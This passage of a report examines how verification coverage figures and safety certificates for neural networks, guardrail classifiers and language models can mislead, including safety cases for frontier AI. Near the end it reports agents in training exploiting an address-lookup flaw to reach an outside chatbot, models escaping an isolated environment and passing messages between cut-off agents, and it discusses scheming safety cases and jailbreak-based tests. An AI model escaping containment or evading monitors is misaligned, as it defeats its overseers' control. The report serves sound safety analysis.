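Another approach is to verify the certifier's own code. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes bugs in an existing certifier that used Lipschitz constants. On one specially prepared network, that certifier reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and robust, but the researchers found successful attacks on 8,682 of the images it had certified. One bug came from a tiny constant that programmers had added to avoid dividing by zero. When a network's weights were very small,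 this constant was large enough to distort L.

They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it never certifies an input that isn't robust. This was feasible because the program only has to compute L once and then compare a few numbers for each input. On handwritten digits, the verified program certified 95.74% of test images, almost the same as the unverified program's 95.76%.

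Its guarantee still assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic, and Murray later found false certificates from this certifier. It also handles only simple, fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added inside each unit). Murray's newer certifier accounts for rounding, and a computer has checked the mathematics behind it, but nobody has verified its roughly 2,000 lines of Python. An engineer currently has to choose between verified code and a certifier that accounts for the network's rounding.

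For verifiers that are too complicated to treat this way, *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents an automatic method for checking the mathematical rules a verifier uses to compute its bounds. The check covers networks of any architecture, but the code that implements a correct rule can still contain a mistake.

Engineers could also skip the real-number model and analyse the program itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 small neural-network programs with known correct answers. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, so about a fifth of the answers they gave were wrong. The standard file format for networks leaves out details of the arithmetic, so someone has to write the exact program before a tool can analyse it.

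Fixing the order of addition in advance makes the verifier's task easier, because the verifier can follow that order. Fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as whole multiples of a small fixed quantity, also makes rounding errors easier to limit. But graphics processors are fast partly because they divide sums among many processing units, and *TAO* (2025) notes that software that guarantees identical results noticeably reduces speed and adds engineering work. The operator also has to preserve this set-up through every software update and hardware replacement.

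Engineers can test the deployed program inside the certified region, where it should never fail. A single failure there means that the proof is wrong or doesn't apply to the deployed program. Passing tests are weaker evidence, because they only put an upper bound on the failure rate in that region.

### When the weights change

A coverage figure applies to one exact set of weights, and even a small change to them can invalidate it. In the toy network from the start of this report, three units switch on at 0.422, 0.424 and 0.426, and the verifier had certified nine of ten slices of the input range. Suppose an engineer compresses the network by rounding these three numbers to the nearest 0.005. They become 0.420, 0.425 and 0.425, and the output is now 2.5 for every input from 0.425 to 1, although it is supposed to stay below 0.5. Rounding moved no number by more than 0.002, but the network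 now fails on every input in five of the nine certified slices.

Compression can be harmless or even remove a defect. Rounding the same three numbers to two decimal places would make the toy network safe everywhere. But an engineer can't tell from the old proof whether compression helped, harmed or made no difference, so after a network is retrained or compressed, its coverage figure is invalid until someone runs the verifier again. The same is true after a change from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, even if every weight can be stored exactly in both formats.

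Whether a developer can recertify a model after every update depends on the method. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, Murray's certifier needs about 20 seconds of preparation and a few milliseconds per image, so an engineer could run it after each update. α,β-CROWN spent 1,000 seconds on each of 2,994 questions about image classifiers without answering them, which amounts to about 35 days on one machine. A developer who updates a model every week could not repeat that without more machines or a shorter time limit.

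Anyone who reports a coverage figure should therefore identify the weights, the arithmetic and the version of the verifier. A cryptographic hash of the weights file (a short fingerprint computed from the file) lets others confirm that the deployed file is the verified one. To identify the arithmetic, they need the number format, the software library and the hardware. The verifier's version matters when someone discovers a bug. After the error in the averaging layers was found, an engineer with a proof from α,β-CROWN had to know whether the tool had used the faulty library and whether the network contained an averaging layer. If both were true, the engineer had to run the proof again.

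## What has been certified about language models?

Robustness proofs for photographs rely on small numerical changes that leave the picture looking the same, such as shifting every colour value by two steps out of 255. Text has no equivalent, because a prompt is a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words from a fixed list) and nothing lies halfway between two tokens. Changing one word can reverse the meaning, as in "lock the door" and "unlock the door", while "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" have the same meaning but share only the word "a". Checking every prompt is also infeasible, since a list of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens.

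To get around this, some researchers have tried verifying a network that takes numerical representations of text as input, and others have tried bounding the probability of a bad response.

### Boxes around sentences

An embedding turns a sentence into a list of numbers, ideally so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A verifier can then work on a box of such lists, as it would for flight measurements. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between such a box and the sentences it is meant to represent.

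Their method produced safeNLP, a benchmark in the yearly verification competition. It uses two collections of sentences, one about whether the user is talking to a machine and one of medical questions. For each sentence in the target class, the researchers made variants by altering letters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. They embedded the variants as lists of 30 numbers and computed the smallest box containing them. The verifier has to prove that a small network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, assigns every point in the box to the right class.

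Ladner and colleagues report that the two best tools settled all 1,080 boxes in 2026, which the results list as "100% solved". The tools proved the property for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662, so they certified 38.7%. Two other tools gave most of their wrong or unsupported answers on this benchmark (86 of 94 for NeuralSAT and 54 of 58 for nnenum).

What the 418 proofs mean for actual sentences is hard to tell because, as Casadio and colleagues point out, usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to any sentence. The refutations are also hard to interpret, since a point where the network fails may not correspond to any sentence. Smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer new sentences. In Casadio and colleagues' experiments, boxes drawn around a sentence's variants, like those in safeNLP, were easier to verify and contained more new sentences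 than purely geometric neighbourhoods of single sentences.

A box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. When the researchers asked a language model to rephrase a question about whether the user was chatting to a human, it returned "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If the embedding puts that sentence inside a verified box, the proof guarantees that the network misclassifies it. This is hard to check for, because nobody can turn an arbitrary point in the box back into text.

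### Classifiers that screen for harmful prompts

A guardrail classifier gives a prompt a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold τ. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to verify three guardrail classifiers they had trained from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each classifier and recorded the list of numbers that reached its last layer for each prompt. They treated each list as a point, then enclosed the points either in a single box or in several boxes, one per cluster.

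The last layer computes

f(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Since σ always rises, the score is lowest where the sum inside it is lowest. If coordinate i runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, the worst point x* has

x*ᵢ = lᵢ if wᵢ ≥ 0, and x*ᵢ = uᵢ if wᵢ < 0.

If f(x*) is above τ, then every point in the box scores above τ. The proof takes one evaluation of the last layer and no search.

Suppose the two coordinates have weights 2 and −1, b is 0 and τ is 0.5. Two toxic prompts land at (1, 1) and (3, 4). Their sums are 1 and 2 and their scores 0.73 and 0.88, so the classifier catches both. The box around them runs from 1 to 3 and from 1 to 4. Its worst point is (1, 4), where the sum is −2 and the score 0.12, so the box fails. That failure may not matter, because perhaps no prompt lands near that corner. But suppose a third toxic prompt lands at (2, 5), where the score is 0.27. The classifier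 misses this real prompt, and no box that contains it can pass.

All three classifiers failed, both with one box and with several. For the single box, this was certain in advance because some of the 10,000 prompts used to draw it already scored below the threshold. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. Kezins and colleagues correctly cite these prompts as evidence that the failures are real, but anyone could have found them without a verifier by running the classifier on all 10,000.

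### What the 90%, 80% and 55% measure

The researchers also produced a probabilistic certificate, and its results are easier to misread. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clouds, to the 10,000 points. They then calculated how much of the mixture lies where the classifier's score is above τ. If cloud c has weight π_c, and the sum inside σ has mean m_c and standard deviation s_c over that cloud, the answer is

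Σ π_c × [1 − Φ((t − m_c)/s_c)], where t = ln(τ/(1 − τ))

and Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a. With a single cloud of mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and τ = 0.5, t is 0 and the result is 1 − Φ(−0.5), or 69%.

At the threshold that best balanced missed toxic prompts against false alarms, this "coverage" was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These are percentages of the fitted mixture. They are not shares of the 10,000 prompts, of all toxic prompts or of attacks. The paper also gives each classifier's recall, the share it caught of 100 toxic prompts in a test set:

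| Classifier | Threshold | Share of fitted mixture above it | Share of 100 toxic test prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100% |
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86% |

The two measures rank the classifiers differently. Llama's 100% is inflated because its threshold equals the lowest score among those same 100 prompts. But a new prompt from the same source would score below that threshold only about 1% of the time, while the mixture implies 20%, so the mixture probably fits badly. For Llama, the researchers had to use a simplified mixture that ignores correlations between coordinates, because the full version needs far more data.

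Lowering the threshold to 0.13 raises BERT's coverage to 100% (after rounding), but one of the toxic prompts used to build the mixture scored 0.070 and would still get through. At the 0.13 threshold, BERT also blocks 59 of the 100 harmless test prompts. A classifier that blocked everything would have perfect coverage, so coverage should be reported with a false-alarm rate.

The certificate also doesn't cover the rest of the classifier. The proof starts after the layers that turn a prompt into numbers, and an unusual wording could make a toxic prompt look harmless in those layers. It doesn't cover other kinds of harm either, such as weapons advice or privacy violations, because all the prompts were examples of toxicity.

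New toxic prompts often fall outside the region. A single box drawn for Llama from 9,900 toxic prompts contained only 23% of the other 100, and using several boxes raised this to 28% at best. So even if the Llama box had passed, the proof would have covered only about a quarter of new prompts from the same collection.

Kezins and colleagues attribute this to toxic prompts being widely scattered inside Llama, and also mention the number of dimensions. A rough calculation suggests that the number of dimensions matters a great deal. In any one direction, a new point has about a 2/9,901 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones. The standard GPT-2 has 768 directions, so if they were independent, a new point would be inside the whole box about 86% of the time. The researchers measured 83%. For Llama, with 4,096 directions, the same calculation gives 44%, so a box in that many dimensions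 will miss many new prompts whatever their subject.

### Bounding the probability of a bad response

A language model picks each token at random, using probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce a safe response one time and a harmful one the next. The simplest certificate for a prompt comes from sampling responses. If n independent responses are all safe, the usual two-sided 95% confidence interval for the probability of a harmful response has an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

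*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) shows how weak these bounds are when the sampling budget is small. Each test allowed 1,000 generated tokens, and the prompts asked for dangerous or illegal information. For one prompt to Microsoft's Phi-4, no sampled response was harmful, but the upper bound on the probability of a harmful response was 26.4%, which corresponds to a sample of only 12 responses.

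The paper's tree-search method gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a model will respond harmfully to a given prompt. All possible responses form a tree that branches at each token, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path. The algorithm searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. It can miss some, so the total may be lower than the true probability but never higher. For a prompt to Llama-3.2-3B, sampling gave a range from 0 to 5.2%, while the tree search proved that the probability was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. Lowering the upper bound to that level by sampling would require about nine million safe responses in a row.

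A lower bound on harm can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. In most of these tests, a response counted as harmful if and only if it contained one of three listed terms.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model responds acceptably. The tool always extends the most probable unfinished response and runs an automatic check on each finished one. If it has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.60 and unacceptable ones with 0.25, and 0.15 is still unexplored, then the model responds acceptably with a probability between 0.60 and 0.75. This applies the earlier coverage inequality to responses, with the big advantage that nobody has to estimate the distribution, because the model computes it.

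A prompt counts as safe if the probability of an acceptable response is at least 90%, risky if it is lower, and open if the bounds don't show which. The 300 prompts drawn for each task combine ordinary benchmark requests with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. The table gives the results for two of the three tasks.

| Model | Insecure code: safe / risky / open | Toxicity: safe / risky / open |
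|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 103 / 143 | 142 / 54 / 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57 / 97 / 146 | 74 / 93 / 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 / 120 / 161 | 0 / 262 / 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59 / 117 / 124 | 1 / 281 / 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25 / 155 / 120 | 1 / 279 / 20 |

The share of prompts certified as safe ranges from 0% to 47%. These figures are for the models under attack, so ordinary users would probably see better behaviour. But "safe" is a modest standard here. If a prompt produces an unacceptable response 10% of the time, someone who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one.

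The bounds also apply only to short responses. The limit is 16 tokens for a third task, on leaked email addresses, and 32 for the other two. The number of branches grows quickly with length, and Wadhwa and colleagues name longer responses as the next problem to solve. They ran the models at one fixed randomness setting, and changing it would change every probability. Repeating the work requires the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't check a model that its developer offers only as an online service.

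### Statistical certificates over many prompts

Because the 300 prompts are a random sample, Wadhwa and colleagues can also make a claim about the whole collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the email-address task are risky for each of the five models, meaning that the model reveals a leaked address more than 10% of the time. For insecure code, the lower bounds run from 27% to 46%, with Llama-3.3-70B the highest. The same calculation can also give a lower bound on safety. Qwen3-4B was proved safe on 142 of 300 toxicity prompts, so at least about 41% of that collection is safe for this model.

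An average over prompts can hide large differences between them. *Lumos* (2025) tested ten prompts, each with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safeguards). For Qwen3-4B, the certified lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safe response averaged 52% and 76%. Seven of the prompts had lower bounds between 54% and 79%, while the other three had upper bounds of 21%.

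Other certificates concern the language models that developers use as judges to screen prompts or responses. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) bounds the share of attacks that such a judge misses. The miss rate is measured on the malicious examples in a set reserved for certification, which the method assumes are independent draws from the attacks the judge will face. If a judge misses 6 of 300, for example, the observed rate is 2% and the 95% upper bound is about 3.9%. An attacker who studies the judge and invents a new approach breaks this assumption, so the bound no longer applies.

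*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds a judge's error rate over pairs of prompts and responses, where a fixed model wrote the responses. If the developer replaces that model, the pairs come from a different distribution and someone has to recompute the bound, even though the judge hasn't changed.

The certification percentages in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) count scoring configurations, not prompts or responses. Each certificate states that a configuration's error rate is no higher than a chosen target. With a generous target of 30%, the best method certified 16% of configurations for recognising names in text, 11% for classification and 8% for answering questions. A certified configuration may still be wrong up to 30% of the time.

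A guarantee that applies to one turn at a time weakens as a conversation gets longer. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 95%, whatever came before, the simple lower bound on the probability that 20 turns are all safe is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) sorts the states of a conversation into groups. It bounds the chance of staying safe within a group separately from the chance of moving safely to another, and reports a guarantee about twice as high as the simple bound.

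A certificate can avoid assumptions about prompts by fixing the output instead. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) bounds the probability that a model produces a particular off-topic text in reply to any prompt, including one written by an attacker. This is a stronger kind of guarantee than the others, but it covers each text separately, and the same harmful answer can be worded in many ways. If a billion versions each have a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the bounds together allow a 10% chance that the model produces one of them. The paper also estimates its worst case from a finite sample of off-topic texts.

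### Can anyone certify a frontier model?

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) set out research priorities after a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee under stated assumptions, and says quantitative bounds might lead to the kind of assurance engineers have for jet engines. But it concludes that current methods can't provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

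*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, says that formal verification scales badly and that it often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody has a formula for them. Testing avoids both problems but lacks adequate measures of coverage.

Later work has made some progress on scale, but it does not overturn the 2025 judgement. Wadhwa and colleagues obtained sound bounds for a model with 70 billion parameters, taking about two minutes per prompt. Their guarantees are only as good as the word lists, code rules and toxicity classifier used to judge the responses, so they did not solve the problem of meaning. The guarantees also cover only 32 tokens of output, which is a sentence or two, while a frontier model working as an agent may write thousands of tokens and act on them.

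*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a newer survey, reviewed 38 studies published since 2022 and also found no method that is sound, complete and scalable while capturing the meaning of a task and leaving the agent useful. When language models translate a requirement from English into formal logic, the result usually has correct syntax but often the wrong meaning, so a verifier may prove the wrong requirement. The survey found that only runtime monitoring, which checks actions as the agent takes them, was already used in deployed products, and its guarantees cover one step or a few. In one study of agents that carry out customer transactions, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to the agent completing its task safely.

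## How can a true coverage figure mislead in a safety case?

A certificate that covers the first 32 tokens of a model's responses may be used in a safety case for releasing the model. Under the definition that the UK's AI Security Institute has adopted, a safety case has to show that a system "is safe for a given application in a given environment". A verifier's result is about a mathematical function and a set of inputs. Engineers have to argue from that result to the safety of the system in its application and environment, and a correct coverage figure can make their argument look stronger than it is.

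### From a proof to a decision to deploy

Suppose property P requires the braking controller to brake hard enough to stop in time, and the verifier has proved P on region C, which contains every sensor reading above 10 metres. Getting from this proof to "the car is safe to deploy" takes seven conclusions, each of which depends on the one above it.

| Conclusion | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|
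| The network, as a mathematical function, has P on C | The proof, and a reason to trust the verifier, such as an independent proof checker |
| The program in the car has P on C | A match between the verified and the installed weights, and an analysis of rounding |
| The car brakes hard enough whenever the real gap is above 10 metres | Measurements of the sensor's error |
| It brakes hard enough in all but a small, known share of driving | Recordings of real driving, and tests at shorter gaps |
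| The controller does not cause accidents | A hazard analysis showing that P rules out the dangerous behaviour |
| The car is safe | Evidence about the brakes, the tyres, the backup controller and the driver |
| The car is safe enough to deploy | A decision about acceptable risk by someone entitled to make it |

The proof establishes only the top line. Formal analysis can supply part of the evidence about rounding, but most of the rest has to come from measurements, recordings, tests and judgement.

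Any of these steps can fail even when the proof is valid. If the sensor can be off by 3 metres, a reading of 12 metres may come from a real gap of 9, and braking that is hard enough for 12 metres may be too gentle for 9. The property may also leave out a hazard. P requires enough braking but does not limit excessive braking, so a controller that stops the car dead on a motorway with nothing ahead satisfies P, even though the lorry behind runs into the car.

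### Five ways to mislead with a true figure

The quickest way to raise a coverage figure is to change its denominator. Suppose a team lists 10,000 street scenarios for a delivery robot, but its verifier can't handle moving pedestrians, which rules out 4,000 of them. The team proves 5,700 of the other 6,000. It can truthfully report 95% of "supported scenarios" or 57% of all scenarios, but the 95% figure leaves out every scenario with moving pedestrians, and those are presumably why anyone wanted a proof.

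Engineers can also choose properties because they are provable. Suppose a hazard analysis lists 20 ways the robot could hurt someone. The engineers express eight of these as formulas, write five properties for each and prove 38 of the 40. "95% of safety properties verified" is correct, yet nobody has proved anything about the other 12 hazards. If the engineers drop the two properties that timed out, the figure becomes 100%. Adding properties that pass vacuously can also raise the figure. None of this requires dishonesty, since people naturally start with the requirements that are easiest to write down. Finalizing the list before anyone runs the verifier stops the team from dropping failures, but the list still omits the 12 hazards.

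Waivers also mislead when they remove hard cases from the total. If a team divides the robot's input space into 1,000 cells, proves 900 of them, and then waives 53 of the rest as unrealistic, coverage rises from 90% to 95% (900 of 947) without any new proofs. The waived cells are unlikely to be a random selection. A verifier with loose bounds fails most often where the network's output is close to the permitted limit, so the unproved cells will tend to include those with the smallest safety margins.

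Even with an honest denominator, the remainder may contain the inputs that matter most. Compare two versions of a car:

- Version A has a proof for 99% of its braking decisions, and the missing 1% are emergency stops on motorways.
- Version B has a proof for 95%, and the missing 5% are manoeuvres in car parks.

If each version fails in one of every 10,000 uncertified decisions, A fails once in a million decisions overall and B fails five times. But if one of A's motorway failures does 100 times as much harm as one of B's bumps in a car park, A does 20 times as much harm as B overall. Weighting inputs by the operating distribution doesn't account for the severity of each failure.

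The last way is to let the certainty of the proof spread to conclusions that nobody has proved. Suppose engineers prove that a car fails on at most one trip in a million, provided their model of the sensor is right. They are 99% sure that it is, and they think the car would fail on one trip in 1,000 if it isn't. Their overall estimate should be

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

which is 11 trips in a million. A better proof would hardly help. If the verifier lowered its bound to zero, the estimate would still be 10 in a million, because nearly all of the risk comes from the assumption about the sensor.

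### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which the British government commissioned from the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the aircraft's safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a training company's republication of the executive summary, blames a "general malaise" for the flaws in the aircraft's safety case. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so drawing up the safety case became a paperwork and box-ticking exercise. BAE Systems, the contractor that did most of the work, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Work on between 40% and 70% of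 the hazards was therefore unfinished, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Haddon-Cave also found errors of fact, analysis and risk classification throughout the safety case, so the finished part was unreliable too.

Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that consultancy fees for one version of the safety case exceeded £3 million and that the exercise diverted resources from managing safety. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety". The faults he listed in the military's safety cases included prior assumptions of safety, neglect of the aircraft's age and audits that covered only process. He had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

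Thirty years of flying is evidence of how often the aircraft had failed so far, under the conditions it had flown in. Like any bound from testing, this evidence weakens when conditions change, and an ageing aircraft changes every year. It also can't show that a particular hazard has been dealt with. A fuel leak next to a hot pipe may be too rare to have started a fire in 30 years and still need a design change.

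The Nimrod team had no formal proofs, but the list of hazards gave it a kind of coverage figure, since at most 60% of them were closed. That figure clearly showed the work was unfinished. The Review also found that at handover BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the task was complete, without disclosing how many hazards remained open. So the customer was misled because it did not get the percentage.

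### Confirmation bias and recorded doubts

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, thinks the task of arguing that a system is safe leads people to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she compares how regulators decide whether a system's risk is acceptable. She would rather have engineers look for how a system could do harm. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that the problems she describes closely match Haddon-Cave's findings.

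If the verifier is sound, confirmation bias can't affect the proof, but it can affect every choice around it, including which scenarios go into the reference set. A team that gets 57% coverage will look for a reason to leave pedestrians out of the set, while a team that gets 95% has little motive to look for scenarios it forgot.

Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown a safety case free of confirmation bias to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also find the objection about confirmation bias credible, though they reject others, such as the complaint that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They point out that nobody has settled whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost, so the lack of evidence for safety cases is not in itself a reason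 to prefer another method.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby kept the safety case but tried to make it include the objections to it. In their method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), engineers explain in ordinary language why the system has the claimed properties and, as far as possible, make each conclusion follow deductively from its evidence. They must also search systematically for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. The finished case records those doubts and the responses to them. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how engineers can also write a counter-case, a full argument that the system is not safe.

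*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes what can happen to a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim. For example, the case for the braking controller might claim that the car spends 70% of its driving time in the certified region, and a reviewer might object that the recordings behind that figure may contain no snow.

- The engineers can defeat the objection by showing that the recordings include 200 hours of snow.
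- They can mitigate it by having the car hand control to the driver when snow falls.
- They can keep it as a residual doubt, in which case whoever approves the car has to accept the risk knowingly.

The method doesn't include a threshold for when a residual doubt is small enough to accept. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the method to a claim that monitoring detects all new cyberattacks within a day, and finds that practitioners have to set the thresholds themselves. A biased team can also dismiss a doubt too easily. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore proposes a standard record for each doubt, or defeater, with its severity, the assumptions behind it and the reason for including or dismissing it. A waiver in a coverage report is in effect a dismissed defeater, so the same record would suit it.

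A single confidence score for the whole argument, reported next to the coverage figure, can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* finds little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offer an example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a historical study. *Defeater Cards* adds that people can manipulate such scores to create an illusion of rigour.

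### Do reviewers catch the flaws?

Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its models could not yet scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals that their developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports outside reviewers' finding that the company had listed defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) and called them important, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. It had not analysed which claims mattered most or how much confidence each one needed. The reviewers hold that nobody can accept the remaining risk while a case has unmitigated defeaters. They also advise reviewers to decide which parts are weakest before reading the developer's own assessment, so that it doesn't steer them.

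*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on DeepMind's case in a worked example about a company called RobotCorp, and it is more tolerant of open doubts. Its table of defeaters leaves some unresolved and warns against reading them as evidence that the case will fail, since the argument relies on control measures as well as on the model's inability to scheme. Two of the open entries are good examples of what a number can hide:

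- The case aims for a risk of 1 in 10,000, but it does not derive that target or assess how confident anyone should be in meeting it. The table rates this doubt as moderate.
- It claims that four properties are jointly sufficient for safety, which requires that no single fault can defeat all four. The table rates this one as high.

Possible shared faults matter for any coverage figure that combines several proofs. If four independent safeguards each fail once in 10 attempts, all four fail together once in 10,000. But if a single fault that disables all four occurs once in 100 attempts, they fail together about 100 times as often, and testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the shared fault.

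Both papers show that careful readers can find gaps in a particular argument, but not how many gaps those readers missed. A controlled test would plant known flaws in otherwise sound safety cases and count how many the reviewers found, much as Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples to test verifiers. One of the planted flaws should be a true coverage figure whose denominator was chosen to make coverage look high, because checking the arithmetic would not expose it.

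### What safety cases for frontier AI ask for

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the guidelines OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls a full safety case "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

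The journalist 卜 describes the requirements in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The safety case has to cover the training meant to align the model, the containment around it and the monitoring of its behaviour. Someone other than the author then looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run, and auditors get enough access to check the argument. The dissent report serves much the same purpose as a counter-case and is a sensible answer to confirmation bias, although a colleague who writes one still works for the company that wants to train the model.

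In November, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* how it applies safeguards at each stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release. The evidence includes alignment tests, replays of recorded coding sessions, and attempts by the company's strongest models to break out of containment. Outsiders also test the most capable models.

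Neither of these accounts lists a verification coverage figure as a requirement. That is reasonable, because nobody can yet prove much about a frontier model, and demanding a percentage would encourage developers to find something easy to prove.

The AI Security Institute also leaves the choice of evidence to the developer. Its *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* sets out a way to argue that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities, and describes safety cases as something that "could provide an approach" to AI safety. The accompanying paper, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), bases the argument on model evaluations, which are tests. Under either approach, a coverage figure would appear only if a developer chose to include one, and developers are more likely to include flattering figures.

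Coverage figures can also mislead when they describe monitoring rather than verification. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models generate during research. Readers could easily misread a claim of "100% monitored" as "100% under control". On 20 September, an agent in training found a flaw in how its environment looked up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. A figure of 100% could have been true throughout, because coverage doesn't measure how quickly a job can be stopped. OpenAI has since built a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

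An incident in July shows the same problem with components. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They went through an internal service that supplied software packages, and also used it to leave messages for agents that were supposed to be cut off from one another. If engineers had proved beforehand that the firewall blocked every direct connection to the internet, the proof could have been correct and complete for the firewall, and the models would still have got out.

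### The case for quantitative guarantees

Some researchers want safety cases to rely much more on proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be a bound on the probability of harm.

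The vancomycin controller described earlier has this form, with equations for the drug's concentration as its world model and a safe maximum as its specification. For a general-purpose assistant, the world model would have to describe computers, people and institutions.

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as well as the model behind it does. To prove that an AI will not help create a dangerous pathogen, for example, someone would need an accurate model of the human body and accurate data about its current state, and nobody has either.

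Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to be uncertain or deliberately pessimistic, just as chip engineers simplify a counter by letting it do more than the real one can. The dispute is then whether a model can be pessimistic enough to be trusted and still permit anything useful. If it assumes that any email might cause a disaster, the only assistant that passes is one that sends no email. A model that is both trustworthy and useful is practical for a drug dose, but it is hard to see what one would look like for an agent with access to the internet.

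By late 2026 the approach has worked for small controllers in well-understood settings, but it has not produced a guarantee of this kind for a frontier model. The main obstacle is now stating exactly what to prove, rather than finding the proof. 日本時事新聞 mentions that OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Those agents started from an exact mathematical statement, but nobody has an exact statement of what it means for an assistant to do no harm. Making proofs easier to find will therefore mostly help with the top line of the table at the start of this section.

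If such a system guaranteed that "the probability of harm is at most one in a million", that bound would hold according to the world model. As the calculation about the car's sensor shows, it may be only a small part of the total risk.

### When a misleading figure is against the law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier model developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

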